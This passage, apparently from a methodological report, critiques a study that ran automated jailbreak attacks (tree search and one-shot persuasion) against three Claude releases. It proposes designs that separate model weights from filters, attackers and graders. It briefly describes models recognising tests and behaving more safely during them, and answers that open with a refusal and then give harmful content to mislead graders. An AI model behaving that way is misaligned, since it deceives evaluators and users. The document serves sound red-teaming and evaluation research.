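All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, keeps up to four of the most promising based on the target's responses, and rewrites those, for up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewords the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and receives no reply. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, one of each kind per request. During the attacks, a scorer model flagged apparent successes. Five AI graders from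 five companies then judged the flagged answers, and an attack counted as successful if at least four rated the answer harmful.

| ASR | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Chance can't explain the differences in the last row, where each margin of error is under half a point. But that row is just the average of the two above it, and under tree search alone Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are practically tied. Of the 380 extra harmful answers that put Fable 5.1 behind Opus 4.8, 362 came from persuasion. (Two other kinds of attack ran only on the older models. Fixed disguises such as ciphers hardly ever worked, succeeding in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.)

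### Splitting the success rate

The models often returned nothing at all. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. A blank can't be harmful, so a model that returns many blanks gets a low attack success rate however it behaves the rest of the time. Franco therefore also reports the share of harmful answers among the non-empty ones. The two quantities are related by

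ASR = *a* · *h*

where *a* is the share of attempts that got an answer and *h* is the share of those answers that were harmful. Dividing the ASR by *h* gives the answer rate for each kind of attack. For Fable 5 under tree search, for instance, it is 5.02 / 9.74, or about 52%.

| | ASR | Harmful among answered (*h*) | Implied answer rate (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 10.13% | 84% |
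| Tree search, Fable 5 | 5.02% | 9.74% | 52% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 12.07% | 73% |
| Persuasion, Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 3.07% | 98% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 0.42% | 0.69% | 61% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 9.50% | 80% |

Each model's two implied rates average out to the overall answer rate in the study, apart from rounding, so the figures are consistent.

Under tree search, Fable 5's ASR is 41% lower than Opus 4.8's, but its *h* is only 4% lower, so nearly all of its advantage comes from answering less often. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, ASR rose by a factor of 1.74, the product of 1.41 from answering more often and 1.24 from its answers being harmful more often.

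Under persuasion, the answer rate explains very little of the difference in ASR. Fable 5.1's ASR is 18 times Fable 5's, but answering more often accounts for a factor of only 1.3. Franco concludes that the three models resist tree search about equally well once they answer, and that they differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion.

### Each model has its own set of answered requests

The calculation doesn't fully support this conclusion. Franco writes that under persuasion the models differ "among prompts they all answered", but each *h* is calculated from the requests that one model answered, and those requests differ between models. Fable 5 answered about 4,000 requests under tree search and Opus 4.8 about 6,600. If the requests that Fable 5 left blank were unusually dangerous, or unusually easy to refuse, its *h* isn't comparable with Opus 4.8's.

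Suppose a model with no filter gets 100 harmful requests. It answers 20 harmfully and refuses the other 80 in a sentence or two. Written refusals count as answers here because they aren't blank. A developer then adds a filter that replaces 40 of the responses with blanks, without changing the model's weights.

| Responses the filter blanks | Answered | Harmful | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
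| 40, of which 12 would have been harmful | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| 40, all of which would have been refusals | 60 | 20 | 33% |

The same weights can therefore produce an *h* of 13%, 20% or 33%, depending on what the filter catches. A filter that works as intended should produce a result like the middle row. In that case, Fable 5's 9.74% would understate its rate without the filter, and its apparent tie with Opus 4.8 would hide the fact that its weights are less robust. If the blanks mostly replaced refusals, as in the last row, 9.74% would make Fable 5 look worse than it is.

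The published totals don't show which is closer to the truth. Suppose, for simplicity, that Opus 4.8 answered every request that Fable 5 answered under tree search. Anywhere from none to all of Opus 4.8's 667 harmful answers could have been to those requests, so its rate on them could be anything from 0% to 16.5%. Fable 5's rate of 9.74% falls within that range.

The persuasion result has the same weakness in principle. Fable 5 left about 3,000 persuasion attempts blank, so all 597 of Fable 5.1's harmful answers could have been to requests that Fable 5 left blank. In that case, Fable 5.1 would have done no worse than Fable 5 on the requests both answered. That pattern is very unlikely, so some of the gap is probably real, but dividing by the number of answers doesn't prove it.

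A better calculation would use only the requests that all three models answered. The implied answer rates guarantee at least 3,000 of these for persuasion and about 640 for tree search. The software logs every attempt, so no new attacks should be necessary. This would compare the models on the same requests, but the result would only describe requests that no model left blank, which may be the milder ones.

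### Did the model or a filter leave the answer blank?

How to interpret a blank response depends on what produced it. If the model refused by returning nothing, the plain ASR is the better measure of its disposition, because dividing by the answer rate would discard the refusals that made the model safe. If an external classifier produced the blank, the plain ASR describes the deployed system, and we don't know how the model would have responded without the classifier.

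Franco describes the blank responses as the model declining to engage, and says that production safeguards such as output filters "are not modelled". But the attacks went through the standard API, where Fable 5 has its own classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a classifier declines a request before the model has written anything, the API returns a normal response with empty content. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that the model's own refusals normally arrive as ordinary text. The blank responses therefore seem more likely to have come from a classifier than from the model.

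The ranking of the three models by number of blanks also fits this explanation. Anthropic lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models with such classifiers, but not Opus 4.8, which returned the fewest blanks. It also says that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* gives the reduction as 60%. A looser filter would explain why Fable 5.1 returned fewer blanks than Fable 5.

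This explanation has problems, though. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for only a few subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. About 9% of the requests were on cybersecurity, judging by the counts in the study. Even if the filter had blocked all of these, they would account for only about 9 of the 44 percentage points of blanks from Fable 5. Biology has no category of its own in the test, and even a very broad biology filter seems unlikely to have blocked most of the requests behind the other 35 points, which covered fraud, hate speech and other subjects. Anthropic now also lists a classifier category for general harms, which could cover much of the rest, but it is unclear whether Fable 5 had such a classifier during the first round of attacks.

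Opus 4.8 also returned blank responses in about 16% of tree searches but only 2% of persuasion attempts. A filter can't easily explain this, because Opus 4.8 may not have one.

Some blank responses may have nothing to do with safety. All the requests passed through a gateway, a service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and forwards them to the model. The gateway could have applied its own filter or turned errors into empty responses. The Fable models always think before answering, so a low output limit could also have cut them off before they wrote anything visible.

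The logs might show whether a classifier or the model refused a request. A refusal by one of Anthropic's classifiers comes with a field that usually names the subject. According to an Anthropic guide to billing for Fable 5, a refusal by the model can carry the same general "refusal" label, so a tester should check the subject field instead, provided the gateway passed it on.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, one that included answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Those were tests of ability, but safety testers could similarly report blanks separately from written refusals and harmful answers.

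### A different attacker for the newest model

Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacker. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, using a version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed as the attacker. Some months later, Franco tested Fable 5.1 against a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, because the old attacker was no longer the strongest available. A stronger attacker usually succeeds more often, so part of Fable 5.1's poor result may be due to the change of attacker. This affects the comparisons with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 equally.

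Franco acknowledges the problem and offers three reasons to think that the new attacker can't explain the whole gap between the two Fable models.

One argument is that a stronger attacker should help about equally with both kinds of attack, whereas the gap is 16-fold under persuasion and "exactly zero" under tree search once blanks are left out. Neither number matches the study's own results. The persuasion gap is 18-fold, or 14-fold without the blanks. The tree-search rates are 9.74% and 12.07%, a difference of 2.3 points (95% interval roughly 1.1 to 3.6), so that gap clearly isn't zero.

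The assumption behind the argument is also doubtful. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, so success depends heavily on how well it writes. Tree search lets a weaker attacker make up for bad first attempts. A better attacker might therefore help most with persuasion, where the gap is largest.

Franco also argues that a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model safer, yet tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often on Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than on Fable 5 (10.2%). This is decent evidence that something other than the attacker's strength changed. But a better attacker could still have raised the success rate on other subjects while Anthropic improved child safety.

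The remaining reason is that both attackers are Qwen models of similar size. But size is a poor guide to ability across generations, and the newer model was chosen because it was stronger.

The size of the persuasion gap is probably better evidence than any of these arguments. When He and colleagues replaced one attacker model with another of about the same size, the success rate of one attack on GPT-4o fell from 65% to 18%, about an 8.5-fold drop in the odds of success. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the odds of success under persuasion rose nearly 20-fold. A change of attacker could easily explain a good part of that rise, but it would need a much larger effect than it had in their test to explain all of it.

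Franco says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, and that nobody has done it. A rerun now would have its own confound, because Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter on 7 August, between the two rounds. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 might therefore give harmful answers more often than before, even if the new attacker were no better than the old one.

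Persuasion offers an easy way around this. Because the attacker has no access to the target's replies, its prompts aren't tuned to any model, and replaying them on another model doesn't give that model the unfair advantage that the later Gemma models had. A tester could send both attackers' prompts to both Fable models in the same week. This would take 31,304 requests and would separate the effect of the attacker from the effect of the release. It would not separate the effect of the release's weights from the effect of its filter.

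### How many graders have to agree

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five graders must call an answer harmful.

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 4.45% |
| 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 4.13% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 9.35% | 3.53% |
| 4 of 5 (used for the main results) | 5.76% | 8.19% | 2.72% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 4.11% | 0.82% |

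Fable 5 does best in every row. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are needed, and better when three or more are needed. The gaps in the top two rows are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to call them ties. Even so, those rows are very different from the bottom row, where Fable 5.1's rate is three times that of Opus 4.8.

In the table, tightening the rule from one vote to four removes 45% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 but only 17% of those on Fable 5.1. This contradicts Franco's argument that using the same panel for every model shifts all the rates in the same direction and leaves the gaps between models intact.

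Requiring four out of five votes is stricter than it suggests, because one grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the answers it saw, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. Most answers therefore need the votes of all four other graders. An earlier version of the study required two out of three votes, which was more lenient than it suggests, because one grader confirmed practically everything and only one more vote was needed.

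The simplest explanation for the change in ranking is that Fable 5.1's harmful answers are more blatant, while more of Opus 4.8's are borderline. But the scorer may also be responsible, because the panel only reviews answers that the scorer flags. In tree search, Franco used Qwen3.7 Max as the scorer for the two older models and the attacker model for Fable 5.1. We can work out how many answers the scorer flagged from the share of flagged answers that the panel confirmed.

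| Share of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, flagged by the scorer | 15.7% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Tree search, confirmed by the panel | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, flagged by the scorer | 5.4% | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| Persuasion, confirmed by the panel | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

The panel confirmed 94% of the answers flagged in the tree search on Fable 5.1, but only 54% of those on Opus 4.8 and 60% of those on Fable 5. The new scorer may have been much stricter. If so, it probably missed some harmful answers that the old one would have flagged, which would make the success rate for Fable 5.1 too low. But a stricter scorer could also raise the rate. If a search stops once the scorer flags an answer, a lenient scorer will often end the search at an answer that the panel later rejects, while a stricter one will let it continue for a more harmful answer.

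The same scorer judged all three models under persuasion, and it flagged Fable 5.1 about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 does worse there whether the panel needs one vote or four. So the swap in ranking at the loosest thresholds comes entirely from tree search, the one attack for which the scorer changed.

No one has compared the panel's verdicts with human judgments on a large scale, but Franco read a small random sample of Fable 5.1's persuasion answers that all five graders had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content, so a grader who read only the openings would have misjudged them. This suggests that the panel's unanimous verdicts are fairly reliable, but it is weak evidence about answers on which the graders disagreed.

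### Which findings hold up

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is the best-supported result. Both models faced the same attackers and scorer in the same round, and Fable 5 did better under both kinds of attack and at every grading threshold. Cybersecurity, a subject for which Anthropic built a filter, accounts for 27% of the difference in harmful answers. Without those requests, the rate of harmful answers is still lower for Fable 5, at 3.0% compared with 5.4% for Opus 4.8. Weighting the ten categories of harm equally gives 2.5% and 5.6%. These results show that the deployed system improved, but not whether the weights did, because the source of the blank responses is unknown.

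Fable 5.1 is very probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, at least through the API. The 18-fold figure is not a reliable measure of the difference, because the attacker and the filter both changed. Persuasion worked best against Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, where it succeeded 45.6% of the time. None of the classifiers Fable 5 launched with covers that subject, so a looser biology or cybersecurity filter is unlikely to explain that result. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and Anthropic calls its results on the company's standard safety tests "mixed" compared with those of Mythos 5. Mixed results are compatible with a specific weakness to persuasion, but they don't suggest that the weights got much worse overall.

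The evidence for ranking Fable 5.1 below Opus 4.8 overall is much weaker. The ranking doesn't hold under tree search or at the two loosest grading bars, and the two models faced different attackers. Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 under persuasion at every bar, but this narrower claim still needs a test that uses the same attacker on both models.

Once the models answer, tree search succeeds more often on Fable 5.1 than on the other two, by more than chance would explain, which contradicts the claim that it works about equally well on all three. The rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are nearly equal, but they come from different sets of requests, so either model could have the higher rate on the same requests.

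The improvement in child safety is also doubtful. Franco cites the drop in harmful answers under tree search, from 76 on Fable 5 to 41 on Fable 5.1, as evidence that targeted fixes work. But harmful answers under persuasion rose from 1 to 34, so the totals over both attacks were nearly the same, at 77 for Fable 5 and 75 for Fable 5.1.

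## What the cases share, and a design that isolates the model

In each of the ten cases so far, a factor other than the weights could have produced some or all of the difference between two results. The table lists that factor, how it affected the newer release's result, and whether the published data allow a correction.

| Case | What differed besides the weights | The newer release looks | Correctable from published data? |
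|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks replayed on Gemma | Attacks tuned to the older model | Safer | Yes, from the fresh searches |
| Expert hours on two unnamed models | A known attack on one, a new attack on the other; possibly developer and filters | Probably safer | No |
| One attempt against 392 | Number of attempts | Worse with more attempts, safer with fewer | Only if every attempt is in the logs |
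| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Filters, system prompt, fallback model | Usually safer | Partly, since Anthropic ran some tests both ways |
| Safe completions | What counts as a good answer | Worse if testers count refusals, safer if they use only the new policy | Partly, from OpenAI's controlled pair |
| More or less reasoning | Reasoning setting | Either | Yes, where both models ran at both settings |
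| System cards | Test sets and metrics | Worse on harder tests, safer on tests built from old failures | Only where the developer reran the old model |
| Graders | The grader's error rates | Either | Only with human labels for each release |
| Evaluation awareness | Share of tests the model recognises | Usually safer | No |
| Three Claude releases | Attacker, scorer and filter | Probably worse (Fable 5.1) | No, though the full logs might help |

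Most of these comparisons lack a result for the old release under the new conditions, or for the new release under the old ones. The comparison is easy to correct if someone has published that result, but it's usually too late to correct it otherwise. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that most faulty success rates can't be repaired afterwards unless the original team logged its experiment in great detail. They ran new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs weren't enough.

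Replayed attacks, added filters and recognised tests usually make the newer model look more robust than it is, while stronger attackers, extra attempts and harder tests make it look less robust. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, partly because different people make them. Developers often test a new product behind its newest filter, while outside teams often use their newest attacker. Both could report their results accurately and still show opposite trends for the same release.

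Testers can hold some of these confounds equal across releases. They choose the attacker, the number of attempts and the grader, and a developer can switch off a filter. But a model's ability to recognise a test is part of its weights, and so is a habit that misleads graders, such as apologising before complying. Testers can't hold these equal, so a good design has to measure them.

### Before the first attack

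Testers need to define "harder to jailbreak" as a measurable quantity before they run a test. For example, they could measure the share of harmful requests of a specified kind that a specified automated attacker can get answered within 20 calls, with a fixed system prompt and no external filter, and then subtract the old release's share from the new one's. They should also decide in advance which comparison is the main one and how large a difference would matter. If two releases are identical and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will falsely show a difference.

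Both releases should then run in the same weeks, with their requests mixed in random order, because closed AI services can change within months. Anthropic's biology filter, for example, changed between the two rounds of attacks on the Fable models. Medical researchers use concurrent control groups for the same reason, since patients treated years ago may have had different care. A tester can check for changes to a service by sending a small fixed set of requests at the start, middle and end of the study. If one release's answers to that set shift, something behind the service has probably changed.

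### Old and new model, filter off and on

Suppose a developer ships an old model without a filter and a new one with a filter. A tester with full access measures the ASR of each model with and without the filter, using 500 requests for each of the four combinations.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 12% |
| New model | 24% | 9% |

Users see a drop from 40% to 9%, or 31 points. The new weights alone remove 16 points (40 to 24), and the filter alone removes 28 (40 to 12). Together that makes 44, which is 13 too many. Some attacks would have failed against either the new weights or the filter, and adding the two effects counts those attacks twice. Statisticians call the correction an interaction:

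−31 = −16 (model) − 28 (filter) + 13 (interaction)

A tester who wants a single figure for the model's share can average its effect with and without the filter. The new weights remove 16 points without the filter and 3 with it, for an average of 9.5. The filter removes 28 points from the old model's rate and 15 from the new one's, for an average of 21.5. These averages add up to 31, but they don't describe any system in use, so the tester should also publish all four cells.

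An interaction can also mean that the filter works less well on the new model. In Anthropic's browser tests, going from Opus 4.8 without safeguards to Mythos 5 with the existing safeguards lowers the attack success rate by 25 points. The model change contributes −1.8 points, the safeguards −31.0 and the interaction +7.8. The two models were almost equally vulnerable without safeguards, so the interaction can hardly come from attacks that the new model would have resisted anyway.

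Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. If new weights cut the attack success rate by a quarter both with and without the filter, there is no interaction on the ratio scale, but there is one in percentage points. The tester should say in advance whether they will estimate a difference in percentage points or a ratio.

The invented example also shows why testing only behind the filter can mislead. If we treat the four cells as separate samples, the margin of error is 5.7 points for the 16-point gain without the filter and 3.8 points for the 3-point gain behind it. A tester who could only run both models behind the filter would find no clear improvement, though the new weights are much harder to jailbreak. The interaction (13 points, plus or minus 6.8) is less certain than the model's effect without the filter because it combines the noise of all four cells.

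### Attacks, settings and graders

Evaluators should run a fresh adaptive search against each release, with the same number of calls to the target. One search per release isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs, as they did for Gemma 2. In the Gemma study, with three runs per model, a difference between two models wasn't significant at the 5% level even when every result for one was higher than every result for the other. With four runs per model, a separation that complete would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

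The tester should also replay each release's successful attacks on the other. Mitra calls the use of old attacks on newer models "forward transfer", and takes a high success rate as a sign that the safety improvements are superficial. A high rate of "backward transfer", where new attacks are used on older models, suggests that the attacks exploit a long-standing weakness. Replaying in only one direction gives one model an unfair advantage, so the tester should do both, which exposes each model to one set of attacks tuned to it and one tuned to the other.

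Combining the replays with the fresh searches helps explain a change in measured robustness. If old attacks fail on the new release but a fresh search succeeds as often as before, the developer has probably blocked known attacks without making the model more robust in general. If attacks found on the new release also break the old one on requests where the old search had failed, the old release was less robust than its score suggested.

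When a better attacker model comes out between two releases, evaluators should run both the old and the new attacker against both releases. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would have needed only two more combinations of attacker and release.

If the estimand names a reasoning effort setting, the tester can fix effort at that setting. Otherwise, the tester should run the lowest, default and highest settings that both releases offer, and count cut-off answers separately.

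Every cell of the design should include harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, to show whether a release has only become more likely to refuse.

Human graders should label a sample of answers from each release without knowing which release wrote them, so the tester can correct for the automated grader's errors. The team should keep the full text of every answer, the reason it ended, the exact model version and each grader's verdict. Franco had kept every verdict, so *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* could show how the ranking of three Claude releases changes with the number of votes required.

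To check for evaluation awareness, the tester can ask each release to pick out test transcripts and can run each scenario in a plain version and a more realistic one. If the new release's advantage shrinks in the realistic version, test recognition may explain part of that advantage.

Even the full design can show only that the new weights are harder to jailbreak under the stated conditions, not whether safety training, greater size or different data made them so. To find out, a developer would need to train two models that differ in only one of these, as OpenAI tried to do with its controlled pair for safe completions. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. A model that recognises a test without giving any sign of it could still behave more safely during the test than in use.

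### How many requests

The number of requests a tester needs depends mainly on the size of the difference. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent requests per release is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. Three of the rows below use rates from Franco's study.

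| Success rates | Requests needed per release |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 5.76% and 2.72% (Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both attacks) | 690 |
| 8.19% and 5.76% (Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, both attacks) | 1,720 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 8.75% and 8.52% (Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, tree search) | 234,000 |

As with saturated tests, the number of requests needed grows quickly as models become more robust. Franco's 7,826 requests were plenty for the second and third comparisons but far too few for the last. However, a gap of 0.23 points would hardly matter, so there is little reason to run a test large enough to detect it.

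These figures assume independent requests. Franco's 15,652 attempts on each model are really 7,826 requests attacked twice, and a request that succeeds under one attack is probably more likely to succeed under the other. Test sets also often contain several versions of the same request. If requests come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the tester needs more of them by a factor of

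1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

With five wordings of each request and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The tester then needs 2,070 requests (414 originals in five wordings each) instead of 690. Adding more wordings of the same few originals would help very little.

### Comparing the releases request by request

A tester can often manage with fewer requests by sending the same ones to both releases and analysing the results in pairs. Suppose 1,000 requests give these results:

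| | New release resists | New release gives harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old release resists | 935 | 7 |
| Old release gives harmful answer | 38 | 20 |

The old release failed on 58 requests and the new one on 27. The two releases had the same result on 955 requests, so those can't show which is better. On the other 45, the new release did better on 38 and the old one on 7. If the releases were equally robust, we would expect these 45 to split about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance.

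Analyzing the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 3.1 points with a margin of error of 1.8. Pairing the results by request gives the same difference with a margin of 1.3, because it removes the variation from some requests being easier to get answered than others.

Pairing saves more requests when the two releases' failures overlap more. For failure rates of 5.76% and 2.72%, a tester needs about 380 requests if both releases fail on the same 2% of requests, and about 260 if every request that breaks the new release also breaks the old one. If their failures are unrelated, pairing saves nothing and the tester still needs about 690. The saving may be small for the three Claude releases, since Franco found that their weak points barely overlap.

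Pairing also works with adaptive attacks, even if the attacker words a request differently for each model, as long as the underlying request is the same. It also lets someone read the seven requests on which the new release did worse. If all seven are about the same subject, the new release may have a specific weakness that the overall improvement hides.

### What outsiders can test

Anyone with enough computing power can run the whole design on a model with open weights. If the model is a closed service, outsiders can choose the requests, the attacker, the budget and the grader, but need the developer's help with most of the rest.

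The filter is the biggest obstacle because it hides what the model would have written. In Franco's study, 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 produced confirmed harmful answers and 43.9% produced blanks. If the filter caused all the blanks, the model's unfiltered rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from 2.7% to 46.6%. The same calculation gives 5.8% to 14.8% for Opus 4.8. That range lies entirely within Fable 5's, so these data aren't enough to tell which model has the more robust weights.

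Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can regrade saved answers but can't test new attacks on it. Developers can update a model or its filter without announcing it. Rerunning a fixed set of control requests may show that something changed, but not what. Some settings are also unavailable, such as running Opus 5.5 without thinking.

Outsiders often can't repeat the developer's own tests either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the strongest benchmark results depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. It adds that such practices are common across the industry, and that Anthropic's card discloses more about model comparisons than the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed.

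Outsiders can still run a useful, smaller version of this design while both releases are available. They would run at least four fresh attack searches on each release, using the same API, the same weeks and an equal number of calls, and then try the attacks that succeeded on each release against the other. They would use the reasoning settings that both releases offer, include harmless requests, check the grader on answers from both releases, and report blank responses separately from written refusals.

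If the results favour the new release, they support a claim such as "In October, through the API at default settings, the new release gave this attacker harmful answers to fewer requests within 20 calls than the old release did, and it did not refuse more harmless requests." This claim is about two deployed systems. The results do not show that better training made the difference.

Outside testers can partly avoid the filter by testing subjects that the developer's classifiers don't cover. A change in robustness on those subjects is more likely to come from the weights. But the testers have to trust the developer's list of subjects, and an improvement on fraud may be weak evidence of one on biology.

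### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

A comparison between two models can matter legally under European Union rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The chapter's drafters assumed 5 to 15, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

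In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) let a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The developer also has to know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison is made separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the newer model has to meet three conditions:

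- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

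A model with this status for a given risk doesn't need independent external evaluation of that risk. If it has the status for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of that report either. It still has to explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

None of the conditions explicitly requires the developer to compare how easily attackers can jailbreak the two models. The benchmark condition seems to be about capability, since a lower score counts as safer, and it is explicitly about capability in the Future of Life Institute's copy. The copies differ slightly in wording, so a developer would need to check the official text. Measuring capability makes some sense for misuse, because a model that lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon may be safe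 even if it is easy to jailbreak. It makes less sense for a model's own unsanctioned actions, where the danger also depends on what the model tends to do.

The third condition covers only known differences in tendencies and safeguards. A developer that never runs the comparison may not know that its new model is easier to jailbreak. The code partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty and ruling out the status if there are other reasonable grounds for concern.

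The code also treats the same model with different safeguards as separate versions and compares one version with another, which is more careful than many published comparisons. If Fable 5 were the reference model for cyberattacks, Mythos 5 could hardly qualify, because it lacks Fable 5's cyber filter, even though the two share weights.

A speaker in a talk on *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has very little left to do for them. That seems reasonable when the smaller models are less capable. A minor update to a flagship model is a harder case. Its capabilities may barely change, so it could meet the benchmark condition, but Fable 5.1's results under persuasion suggest that such an update can make a model easier to jailbreak.

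The biggest weakness of the "similarly safe" status is that it waives a requirement that applies to other models: the developer must give independent evaluators free access, after release, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders need that access, with filters off, to check whether the weights are as safe as before. So when a developer claims that a model is similarly safe, outsiders lose the easiest way to test the claim.

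The code's standards for evaluations would help if they applied to the whole comparison. They include adequate sample sizes, statistical power, control of confounding variables, blinded human graders and repeat tests with safeguards of different strengths. The benchmark runs have to meet these standards, but the code doesn't clearly apply them to the judgement about known differences.

A developer should also not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of similar safety. With 200 requests per release, a test would miss a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% about half the time. Medical researchers use a "non-inferiority" test for this purpose, which asks whether the data rule out a new treatment being worse by more than a stated margin. If both releases have a true success rate of 5%, a tester needs about 1,500 requests per release for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more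 than two points, and about 5,900 for a margin of one point. (These figures use a one-sided 5% level and no pairing.)

### Can anyone separate the parts, and afford to?

Grading both releases under both policies prevents a change in the tester's definition of harm from looking like a change in the model. This works even though refusal training and policy cannot be fully separated. OpenAI, for example, trained its policy of safe completions into GPT-5's weights, so the policy is now part of the model's disposition.

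The model and the filter can also be hard to separate. Fable 5's cyber filter relies on a probe built for that model, so the developer would have to build a matching probe for the old weights, and the interaction would then include any difference in quality between the two probes. The result would be harder to interpret but still useful. Building the missing cell is clearly possible, since Anthropic has already put Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

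Cost is a more serious objection. Two models, two filter settings, three reasoning levels and two attackers make 24 combinations. With 690 requests per combination and a maximum of 20 calls per request, the design could need up to about 330,000 calls, before any replays, repeated searches or human labels. Franco gave up on running a third kind of adaptive attack against Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

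Some of the most useful additions take little time. Mitra's 12 fresh searches on the Gemma models took about four hours each, while the 36 replays took about eight minutes each, or under five hours in total. Testers can also make better use of their attempts. Franco used about 47,000 attempts to try fixed disguises on Fable 5, and they hardly ever worked. Running the newer attacker's persuasion prompts on Fable 5 would take only a sixth as many.

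A developer doesn't need full-size samples for all 24 combinations either. To claim that training made a model harder to jailbreak, it mainly needs to test both models with the filter off, at one reasoning setting and against the same attackers. It can use smaller samples in the other combinations to look for large interactions. If it can't run even those tests, it can report that the deployed system improved without attributing the improvement to the model.
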